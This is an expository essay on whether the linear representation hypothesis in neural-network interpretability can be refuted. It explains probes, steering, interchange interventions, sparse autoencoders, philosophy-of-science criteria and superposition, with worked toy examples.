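# Whether the Linear Representation Hypothesis Is Falsifiable

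## The hypothesis, the tools behind it, and what refutation means

The linear representation hypothesis holds that artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models and image classifiers, represent the properties they work with (such as that a sentence is in French or that a photograph contains a dog) as directions in the space of their internal activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, build many of their methods on it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted five papers up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They also complain that the literature has not consistently treated the hypothesis as something an experiment could refute.

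The complaint matters because experiments have found several apparent counterexamples, yet researchers still hold the hypothesis in one form or another. Judging whether they should requires some background on what the hypothesis is, how people test it, and what refuting a hypothesis involves.

### Activations, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces at a given position in the input is the activation there. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A feature is a property that someone claims the network represents. The hypothesis pairs features with directions, which are fixed arrows in the activation space.

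Take a made-up layer with only two neurons, where each neuron supplies one of the two numbers. Let the direction for "French" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "plural" be (0.8, −0.6). Both arrows have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A text with a French value of 3 and a plural value of 1 then produces the activation

$$3 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 1 \times (0.8,\ -0.6) = (2.6,\ 1.8).$$

To get the French value back, multiply the activation by the French direction entry by entry and add up: 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. The same operation with the plural direction gives 1. Neither neuron on its own would do, since the first neuron's 2.6 mixes both features. (Had the two directions not been perpendicular, each reading would have picked up a bit of the other feature, which becomes a real issue when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.)

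Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, put this in general form. They call a representation linear if each feature $f_i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and if several features that are active together, with values $x_{f_1}, x_{f_2}, \ldots$, produce the activation

$$x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2} + \ldots$$

Under the hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Only this step from features to activation has to be linear. The features can be, and almost always are, complicated nonlinear functions of the input, since no weighted sum of pixels detects dogs.

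A two-neuron layer would break the rule if it placed every French text somewhere on a circle of radius 2 around the origin and every other text on a circle of radius 1. Anyone who measured a text's distance from the origin could tell perfectly whether it was French. But no single direction would separate the two groups, because any straight line that keeps the whole outer circle on one side also keeps the inner circle on that side.

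The idea is older than the 2022 paper. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the word vectors a language model had learned and found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". The difference between a male word and its female counterpart seemed to be roughly the same vector for every pair. The results were impressive but uneven. The method correctly answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions, and Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. In *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020), Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors encode some regularities of this kind.

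Elhage and colleagues argue that the way layers work favors representing features as directions. A typical layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. If the previous layer encodes a feature as a direction, a neuron can pick it out in a single step, using weights that point the same way. With the two circles above, the network would need extra layers to recover the property before using it. Neurons that match their input against a template of weights also naturally produce directional features, because their response grows with the quality of the match. And a layer that has learned to respond to a direction will also respond to it in unfamiliar inputs, so the network can learn from less data. Elhage and colleagues grant that one can build nonlinear representations and read them with several layers, but their intuition is that these are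 generally inefficient. This argument gives a reason to expect many linear features, but a much weaker reason to expect all features to be linear.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) also concedes that whether a representation counts as linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". It considers three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper was written with the last definition in mind, which it admits is slightly circular.

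### What the tools measure

Nobody can observe a feature directly. Researchers instead use a handful of procedures, each of which measures something slightly different from whether the network represents the feature as a direction.

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a feature from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network. For the activation $h_k$ at layer *k*, their probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$, where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, and the network stays unchanged. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed. A low error means that a linear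 function can recover the property from the activation. It is limited evidence of what the network has learned, because even the random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut the error from 8% to 2% in Alain and Bengio's experiments. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews remedies, including a control by Hewitt and Liang, who retrain the probe on randomised labels and subtract its score from the original one. Belinkov also warns of a problem that is harder to fix, which is that a probe can find information the network never uses. He cites experiments in which a probe learned to predict a property that was useless for the task the network had been trained on.

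**Steering** is used to investigate whether the network uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and watches the output. In the toy layer, adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) moves the activation from (2.6, 1.8) to (3.8, 3.4). The French reading rises to 5 and the plural reading stays at 1, so the output should become more French but no more plural. In a well-known real case from Templeton and colleagues (2024), which Lee and colleagues describe, strengthening one direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering tests whether a direction is enough to change behaviour, but it cannot show that the network ordinarily relies on that direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside* about a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, where other,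 unidentified structures may also matter for refusal.

An **interchange intervention** takes new activation values from another input instead of inventing them. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input, replaces part of the activation with what that part would have been for a "source" input, and lets the computation finish. To interpret the result, the researcher needs a guess about the algorithm to predict what the output should now be. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a tiny example. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "true" only if both are 1. The network's two hidden neurons hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. The output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8, and a positive result means "true". The network gets all four cases right.

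Now suppose the first neuron stores the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap in the first neuron's value from the source. If the supposition is right, the network should behave as though both inputs were 1 and output "true". The base gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source gives a first value of 0.60. The output after the swap is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false", so the prediction fails.

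**Distributed alignment search**, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, drops the assumption that a variable sits in particular neurons. It learns a rotation of the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. As Lee and colleagues write it, the new activation is

$$R^{\top}\left[(I - \Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right],$$

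where *R* is the learned rotation and Π keeps a preset number of the rotated coordinates. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, adjusts *R* until the outputs match what the supposed algorithm would give. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates left over as a subspace for activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour in question. In the two-input network the answer is easy to see by eye. Undo the 20-degree rotation, and the two new coordinates simply are the two inputs, so every swap comes out as it should.

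The score for this method is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues got 100% on a language task where the variable was supposed to be whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer inspection showed that the subspace held two separate representations of word identity and did not encode the entailment relation itself. So a perfect score shows that a subspace plays the right causal role in the algorithm as described, but the researcher can still be wrong about what is stored there.

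A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild activations as $h \approx Dz$ without an advance list of features. The columns of *D* are a large dictionary of directions, and *z* gives the amount of each to use. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of *z*, and the second penalty pushes most entries of *z* to zero. People then name an entry by looking at the inputs that activate it. Barez and colleagues note that this method assumes activations are approximately sums of feature directions. If that holds, earlier work on sparse dictionaries gives fair confidence that the method can find those directions. But a sparse autoencoder can only return directions, because its decoder only adds directions together, so a long list of sensible-looking ones is poor evidence for linearity. What it fails to reconstruct is more informative, as is how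 much worse the network performs when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

### What it takes to refute a hypothesis

The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), held that a scientific claim must rule out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it implied that starlight would bend by a specific amount near the Sun, and the eclipse photographs of 1919 could have shown a different amount. Lee and colleagues apply Popper's standard to the linear representation hypothesis and find that the usual formulation has difficulty meeting it.

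If a feature may be any function of the input, the 2022 formula is true of any set of activations and rules out nothing. For example, the activation (2.6, 1.8) equals 2.6 × (1, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 1), so the formula holds exactly if we call the first neuron's output one feature and the second neuron's output another. The same works for every input and every network, including the one that puts its French texts on the outer circle. The hypothesis is therefore falsifiable only if researchers restrict what may count as a feature, and they have to state that restriction before looking at the activations.

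Suppose somebody does. A failed prediction still doesn't settle the matter, for a reason that the physicist Pierre Duhem gave in 1906 and that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pressed much further in 1951. A hypothesis *H* seldom implies an observation by itself. It needs auxiliary hypotheses, further assumptions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and the inference runs from the whole bundle to the prediction *P*:

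$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \ldots \wedge A_n) \rightarrow P.$$

When *P* turns out false, at least one member of the bundle must be false, but logic alone can't determine which. If a linear probe fails to find a feature, the network may not represent the feature linearly. Or the researcher may have probed the wrong layer, used too few examples or bad labels, named a variable slightly different from the one the network tracks, or set the tolerance for error too low. The problem is hard because each of these excuses is sometimes correct.

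In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, rejected the assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where an unseen one would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury was also straying from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed that it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's theory.

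Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, made such episodes the focus of his account of science around 1970. He thought it normal and reasonable for scientists to protect a central idea by revising the assumptions around it. He judged a revision by whether it predicted some new fact, beyond the failure it was meant to explain, and whether any of those new predictions came true. A line of research is progressing if it keeps producing such predictions and degenerating if its revisions only explain failures already observed, even if it is never decisively refuted. Popper had earlier proposed a similar rule, that an added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable.

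A good revision makes a new prediction that could turn out to be false. Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain anomalies in Mercury's orbit, was a good revision by this standard because astronomers could search for it where it was predicted to be, and they found that the prediction was wrong. A bad revision would have been to say that some unspecified influence acts on Mercury with whatever strength the data require.

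The same test applies to activations in the two-neuron network. When the swap on the first neuron failed, Geiger and colleagues blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that the variable lines up with a neuron. Suppose somebody chose a 40-degree rotation only to repair that swap. The output after the swap would become 0.12, which is "true" as required. But the rotation also affects swaps between other pairs of inputs. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the first input is 1 in both, so swapping it should leave the answer "true". The 40-degree rotation gives −0.40, which is "false", while the 20-degree rotation gets this swap and all the others right. "The variable lies along some rotated axis" was therefore a real hypothesis, because swaps that played no part in choosing an axis can show that it is wrong. "The variable is in there somehow, in a form that swaps can't reach" would have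 repaired the failure equally well, but without making any prediction that could turn out wrong.

Lakatos's standard sets no deadline. Paul Feyerabend objected that a degenerating programme can always recover later, so the standard never requires anyone to abandon it. That seems right, but the standard is better suited to judging individual revisions than to deciding when to reject a whole hypothesis, and the debate over linear representations is mostly about individual revisions.

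Chris Olah, who contributed to the 2022 paper, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that definitions in interpretability should stay fluid. He recommended Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which shows mathematicians reworking their definitions in response to counterexamples. This is sensible advice for a young field, but a mathematician who changes the definition of a polyhedron must still prove the theorem under the new definition. Interpretability researchers have no theorem to prove, so when they change the definition of a feature, they should make a prediction instead.

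Whether a counterexample can refute the hypothesis depends on whether the claim is about all features or only some. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, so a single feature that the network uses but does not represent as a direction would refute it, though establishing that there is such a feature means dealing with Duhem's problem. The weak version says only that some features are directions. A single good example proves it, and no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can reply that the feature in question wasn't among the "some". Lee and colleagues make this complaint. To refute the weak version, one would have to check every feature of every network and find that none is a direction, but nobody has a complete list of the features of even one large model, and people keep building new models.

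## Several different claims under one name

In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk about language models, Veitch (2023) said he first wanted to find out whether the linear representation hypothesis is true. He soon turned instead to working out what it means, because he had found at least three different things that people called a linear representation, with no obvious reason for them to go together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches a similar view mathematically and describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family of claims".

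The claims differ in how many features they cover and what shape a feature takes. Some concern how the network encodes features in an activation, while others concern how someone can read them out. Some also require the network to use the features. An experiment can therefore refute one claim without refuting another.

### How many features, and of what shape

The split between the strong version (all features) and the weak version (some features) comes from a 2024 essay by the interpretability researcher Lewis Smith, as Lee and colleagues record. If *F* is the set of features a network uses, and *L(f)* means that the network represents *f* as a direction, the two versions are

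$$\text{strong: } \forall f \in F,\ L(f) \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \exists f \in F,\ L(f).$$

Smith accepts the weak version and doubts the strong one. Many researchers probably believe something in between, for instance that nearly all features, or all the important ones, are directions. Neither version expresses that view, and testing it would require a way to count features.

Both versions also require each feature to be a single direction, so it contributes one number times one vector, $x_f W_f$. Under a more permissive claim, a feature can contribute $U_f z_f$, where $z_f$ is a list of *k* numbers and the *k* columns of $U_f$ span a subspace of the activation space. Chris Olah, among others, has argued that such a feature still counts as linear.

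*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) investigates one such claim, the linear subspace hypothesis, which it traces to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). Under this hypothesis, all the information about a concept such as verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural) lies in a linear subspace. This can be tested, because deleting the subspace from the activations should then remove all the information about the concept. In the experiments, deletion removed most of the information about verbal number and about some kinds of sentiment in restaurant reviews, which falls short of the prediction, though it could have removed much less.

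The subspace claim needs a stated value of *k*, well below the number of dimensions *d*. The whole activation space is a linear subspace of itself, so the claim can't fail when *k* = *d*. Even with a small *k*, the claim doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. If the two circles of French and other texts lay in a plane inside a 100-dimensional space, all the information about French would lie in a two-dimensional subspace, as the claim requires, but a linear probe would still fail.

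### Getting features in and getting them out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. One is about encoding, and it is the familiar sum of feature directions. With $z_i(x)$ for the value of feature *i* in the text *x*, and $a_i$ for the feature's direction, which they call its representation vector, the activation is

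$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(x)\,a_i.$$

The other, linear accessibility, is about decoding. Each feature has a probe vector $b_i$ such that, for every text in some stated set,

$$|\,b_i \cdot h(x) - z_i(x)\,| < \varepsilon.$$

Putting the encoding formula into the probe shows how they are related:

$$b_i \cdot h(x) = z_i(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j(x)\,(b_i \cdot a_j).$$

The probe works if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and the second term, the interference, is small. So a feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). These aren't perpendicular, but the probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover both features exactly.

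Now add a third feature, "plural", with the vector (0, 1), and suppose that only one of the three is ever active at a time. The direction of an activation still identifies the active feature, since an activation along (0.6, 0.8) has to be "happy". But no linear probe can read out "cat" exactly, because it would have to return 1 for the first vector and 0 for the other two, and its two adjustable numbers can't meet all three conditions. Although the encoding is linear, the best available probe, (0.75, −0.25), is off by 0.25 on every feature: it returns 0.75 for "cat", 0.25 for "happy" and −0.25 for "plural".

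Garg and colleagues prove that this gap persists at scale. If a layer stores *m* features and at most *k* are active at once, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough when the decoder may be any function. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$, and $k^2\log m$ is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed with an unrestricted decoder and nearly quadruples them with a linear one. So a failed linear probe doesn't refute additive encoding.

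A successful probe doesn't establish the encoding formula either. For example, a layer could store a number *x* as the pair (*x*, *x*²). The probe (1, 0) would return *x* exactly, but the activation would not be *x* times a fixed vector. If a researcher added (1, 0) to the activation for 1, which is (1, 1), the result would be (2, 1). The probe would read 2, but the network never produces (2, 1), because its activation for 2 is (2, 4). A defender can reply that *x*² is a second feature, which makes the formula hold again, but this unlimited freedom in choosing features stops the formula from ruling anything out.

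Another reason not to treat probe vectors and steering vectors as interchangeable, even when they contain the same numbers, is that they change differently when the layer's coordinates change. In the two-neuron layer with the French direction (0.6, 0.8), if we double the first neuron's output and halve the weights the next layer applies to it, the network's behaviour stays the same. The activation (2.6, 1.8) becomes (5.2, 1.8), so the probe must become (0.3, 0.8) to still give a French value of 3, while the steering vector must become (1.2, 0.8) to keep its effect. In general, as Yao and colleagues point out, when an invertible matrix *A* changes the coordinates, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av* and a probe *w* becomes $A^{-\top}w$. To match one with the other, a researcher has to choose an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Neither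 the encoding claim nor the decoding claim specifies one, yet researchers routinely compare probes with steering vectors by the angle between them.

### Present in the activation, or used by the network

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, the step from the input to the activation, from its use, the step from the activation to the output. Formation requires a linear function that recovers the feature:

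$$w \cdot h(x) + b \approx f(x).$$

To state the claim about use, let *g* be the rest of the network. If an intervention changes the activation from *h* to *h′*, and with it the feature's value from *f* to *f′*, then *g(h′)* should be the output that corresponds to *f′*.

A feature might be readable from a layer even though every later layer gives it a weight of zero. In the example of the two circles, later layers might instead measure each activation's distance from the origin. The network would then use the French feature without representing it as a direction. Refuting the strong version therefore requires evidence both that the network relies on a property and that no direction represents it.

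### Three notions that meet at the output layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, took the three things that people called a linear representation and proved how they connect:

- **Subspace:** the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", and likewise for every pair of words that differ only in this concept.
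- **Measurement:** a linear probe gives the probability that the concept takes a particular value.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

The connection comes from the way a language model ends. By its last layer the model has turned the text so far, *x*, into a vector λ(*x*). It also holds a vector γ(*y*) for every word *y* in its vocabulary, and it computes the probability that *y* comes next as

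$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y'))}.$$

Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king". The denominators are the same and cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

This much is plain algebra. It holds for any two words, "queen" and "carburettor" included, whether or not the model represents anything linearly. The hypothesis enters with the subspace notion. If the difference for every male–female pair is a positive multiple α of one shared direction $\bar\gamma$, then the right-hand side becomes

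$$\alpha\,\lambda(x)\cdot\bar\gamma,$$

and one direction gives the log-odds for "queen" over "king", "woman" over "man" and all the rest (α may vary from pair to pair). An experiment can refute the claim only by finding that the differences aren't parallel. The formula also concerns the model's choice between two words, which isn't quite what an ordinary probe measures. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for French could pick up some of the male direction, whereas the direction from word pairs would not.

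An intervention that adds *c* times a vector $\bar\lambda$ to λ(*x*) changes the log-odds by $\alpha c\,\bar\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma$. If $\bar\lambda$ is to turn "king" into "queen" without also pushing the output towards French, its dot product must be positive with the male–female direction and zero with the English–French direction. Park and colleagues call two such concepts causally separable because they can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show by covering all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, since a word can't be both French and Russian.

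Their **causal inner product** is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. In matrix form it multiplies two directions as $\bar\gamma_W^{\top} M \bar\gamma_Z$. The matrix *M* then converts a concept's word direction into its steering vector,

$$\bar\lambda_W = M\bar\gamma_W,$$

because this vector has a product of zero with the direction of every separable concept. If the male–female direction is (1, 0) and the English–French direction is (0.6, 0.8), *M* converts the first into (1, −0.75), which leaves the choice of language alone. Steering with (1, 0) itself would also have pushed the output towards French. This is useful in practice because researchers can build steering vectors from lists of word pairs, which are much easier to find than pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one respect.

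Training doesn't single out this inner product or any other. Park and colleagues estimate *M* as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The estimate assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated. This still leaves *d* numbers free, which they admit they have no principle for choosing. A *d*-dimensional space holds at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product, so a model with more mutually separable concepts than dimensions could satisfy the definition only approximately.

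"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, using between 4 and 63 word pairs for each. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats", the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs far better than the differences between random words did. Adding concept vectors also steered the model's output. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male–female vector made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

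The theorem depends on λ(*x*) going directly into the output formula. An activation from an earlier layer passes through more nonlinear layers first, so the proof doesn't show that the log-odds are a linear function of it. Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers. Most of the other evidence comes from those layers, so the theorem can't explain most of the findings people cite alongside it. Lee and colleagues cite one investigation of a 28-layer model in which probing and steering both worked best at the 15th layer. They also note that researchers have most often found nonlinear representations in the last layer.

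It also leaves out concepts that can't be expressed by a pair of single words, such as truthfulness. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal, but still only at the last layer.

### Random vectors are nearly perpendicular too

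Part of the evidence for the causal inner product was that most of the 27 concept directions were nearly perpendicular under it. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this would happen anyway. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors in *n* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. LLaMA-2's word vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Rescaling by the inverse covariance, as the causal inner product does, pushes the word vectors even further apart.

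When the later paper's code was rerun on new lists of words, joy came out perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made up of unrelated objects showed the same geometry as animals, and so did word vectors from an untrained model. The definition also has a gap. It requires separable concepts to be perpendicular but allows other pairs to be perpendicular too, so an inner product that made every pair perpendicular would satisfy it.

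This objection seems decisive against treating perpendicularity as evidence that a model has organised its concepts. Random vectors can also produce the overlap that Park and colleagues could cite in reply, between some related concepts such as English-to-French and French-to-German, because the two concepts share French words. If the vectors *E*, *F* and *G* for the English, French and German words are perpendicular and equally long, the differences *F* − *E* and *G* − *F* have a cosine of −0.5. The objection doesn't apply to the parallel word differences, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions almost never line up. The alignment across 26 concepts therefore still needs an explanation. The steering results are also unaffected, since they don't depend on perpendicularity being surprising.

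### Why the weak version is the hardest to refute

The one failure among the 27 concepts, the thing–part relation, is a candidate counterexample to the strong version. A defender of that version would have to argue that 13 word pairs were too few or that the model doesn't use the relation. A defender of the weak version can simply accept the failure, because that version claims only that some features are represented linearly. Lee and colleagues parody this reply as "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" and conclude that the weak version is the most difficult one to handle. They think most papers that mention the hypothesis rely on the weak version, because its wording is loose enough to fit nearly all of them.

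Supporting evidence doesn't accumulate in the usual way. Two studies of "gender" may concern different features: Park and colleagues turned "king" into "queen", while Templeton and colleagues looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Language models also keep changing, so a result about one may not hold for its successor, whereas physicists can build on old measurements because the laws of nature stay the same.

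The weak version, that some features are directions, is misused when someone cites it as a reason to expect that the next feature, in another layer of another model, will also be a direction, because it implies nothing about the next case. Lee and colleagues would prefer that researchers state the claim for a specific feature, model, layer and dataset.

### What follows from what

In the table, the three notions of Park and colleagues apply to the final layer only.

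| If this is true | does this follow? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All features that the network uses are directions | Some are | Yes, if the network uses any features |
| Some features are directions | All are | No |
| A feature is a direction | It occupies a linear subspace | Yes, a one-dimensional subspace |
| A feature occupies a subspace of two or more dimensions | A linear probe can read it | No: the two circles |
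| Features enter the activation additively | A linear probe can read each of them exactly | Only if no feature's vector is a weighted sum of the others' |
| A linear probe can read a feature | The feature enters additively | No: the pair (*x*, *x*²) |
| A linear probe can read a feature | The network uses it | No: later layers may ignore it |
| The network uses a feature | A linear probe can read it | No: later layers may compute a distance from the origin |
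| Word differences for a concept are parallel (subspace) | One direction gives the log-odds for every word pair (measurement) | Yes |
| A trained probe predicts a concept | Word differences for the concept are parallel | No: the probe may rely on a correlated property |
| One direction gives the log-odds for every word pair (measurement) | Some vector changes this concept and no separable one (intervention) | Only if the concept's direction is not a weighted sum of the separable concepts' directions |
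| Steering along a direction changes the output as predicted | The network ordinarily relies on that direction | No |

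## Superposition as an explanation for imperfect linearity

Linear probes often make mistakes. These could mean that the feature isn't a direction, or that it is a direction but other features interfere with the probe. Such interference can occur when a network stores more features than its layer has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so a probe for one feature also picks up a little of the others.

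Superposition would be a poor explanation if it could account for errors of any size. That depends on how much a defender of the hypothesis is willing to specify about the other features.

### How much noise to expect

Give every feature a direction of length 1, and let the probe for feature *i* be the feature's own direction $a_i$. If $z_j$ is the value of feature *j*, the interference in the reading is

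$$\sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(a_i \cdot a_j).$$

Inactive features have a value of zero and add nothing to the error, so the error depends on how many features are active at once and how much their directions overlap with $a_i$.

Suppose that training scattered the directions at random. In *d* dimensions, each overlap then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, as with the random vectors discussed earlier. If *k* other features are active with a value of 1, the interference is a sum of *k* such overlaps. They are independent, so their variances add up to *k*/*d*, and the noise has a standard deviation of

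$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

Now take a layer with 4,096 dimensions and count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives these error rates:

| Other active features (*k*) | Standard deviation of the noise | Readings on the wrong side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 in a million |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% |

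Interference is negligible with 50 active features, but with 400, a probe for a perfectly linear feature is wrong roughly one time in twenty. If the layer stores 100,000 features, probes would falsely detect 5.5% of the inactive ones, or about 5,500, compared with the 400 that are active.

A trained probe can do better than the feature's own direction by tilting away from the features that interfere most. But when there are far more features than dimensions, all equally common and pointing in random directions, the interference is roughly equal in every direction, so tilting helps little.

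The same calculation can explain away other disappointing results. Steering can have side effects because adding $10a_i$ to an activation changes every other feature's reading by ten times that feature's overlap with $a_i$. This would push about 70 of 100,000 absent features over the threshold. A sparse autoencoder can miss a feature whose value is smaller than the noise around it. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss a related effect in the weights that connect features, which they consider a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on one example.

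### What small networks do with too many features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to show whether superposition happens at all. They invented *n* features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list of values *x* into fewer numbers, $h = Wx$, and then recover it with

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

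ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature *i*. The experimenters made up the features, so they knew what the network was storing. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes superposition the "ground truth" of these networks and more than a convenient way to describe them.

Training pulls in two directions. For equally important features, when only one is active and has a value of 1, the error is

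$$\sum_i \big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2.$$

The sum on the left falls as the network represents more features, and the sum on the right rises as their directions overlap. Negative overlaps cause no error here, because ReLU turns a negative reading for an absent feature into zero, the correct value. When Elhage and colleagues left out ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

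The smallest case has two features and a single dimension. The network can represent only one feature, or it can use superposition and store both in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1]. Superposition causes no error unless both features are active. If each is active with probability *p* and the biases are zero, its average squared error is *p*²/3. Keeping one feature and always guessing the average value of the other gives an error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Superposition therefore has the lower error only when *p* is below 4/7. At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 without it.

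Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for each arrangement across a range of sparsities and relative importances, then trained ten networks at each point in that range. Both the calculation and the trained networks showed an abrupt switch from one arrangement to another.

With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the networks produced something stranger. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets,

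$$D_i = \frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_{j} |W_j|^2\cos^2\theta_{ij}}.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features *i* and *j*. Two features in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each. As features became rarer, the fractions clustered at a few values that correspond to regular shapes instead of varying smoothly: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions). They cluster because minimizing the interference term resembles the classic physics problem of how charges that repel each other spread out over a sphere.

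Elhage and colleagues explained the clusters only after seeing them, so they hadn't predicted the shapes. But their explanation fits details that could have contradicted it. Five charges on a sphere form a triangle with one point above it and one below. If five features in that arrangement shared the three dimensions equally, each would get 3/5 of a dimension. In the networks, each feature in the triangle instead had 2/3 of a dimension and each of the other two had 1/2, as expected if the triangle and the pair don't interfere with each other.

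The experiments also suggest how features should be arranged when they aren't independent. The toy networks gave perpendicular directions to features that always occurred together, or placed them side by side if there wasn't enough room. They gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. In principle, researchers could look for the same pattern in a language model. Elhage and colleagues doubted whether it would appear there, and thought the geometry in particular might be "too elegant to be true" outside toy networks. Finding no pentagons in a language model would therefore be weak evidence against superposition.

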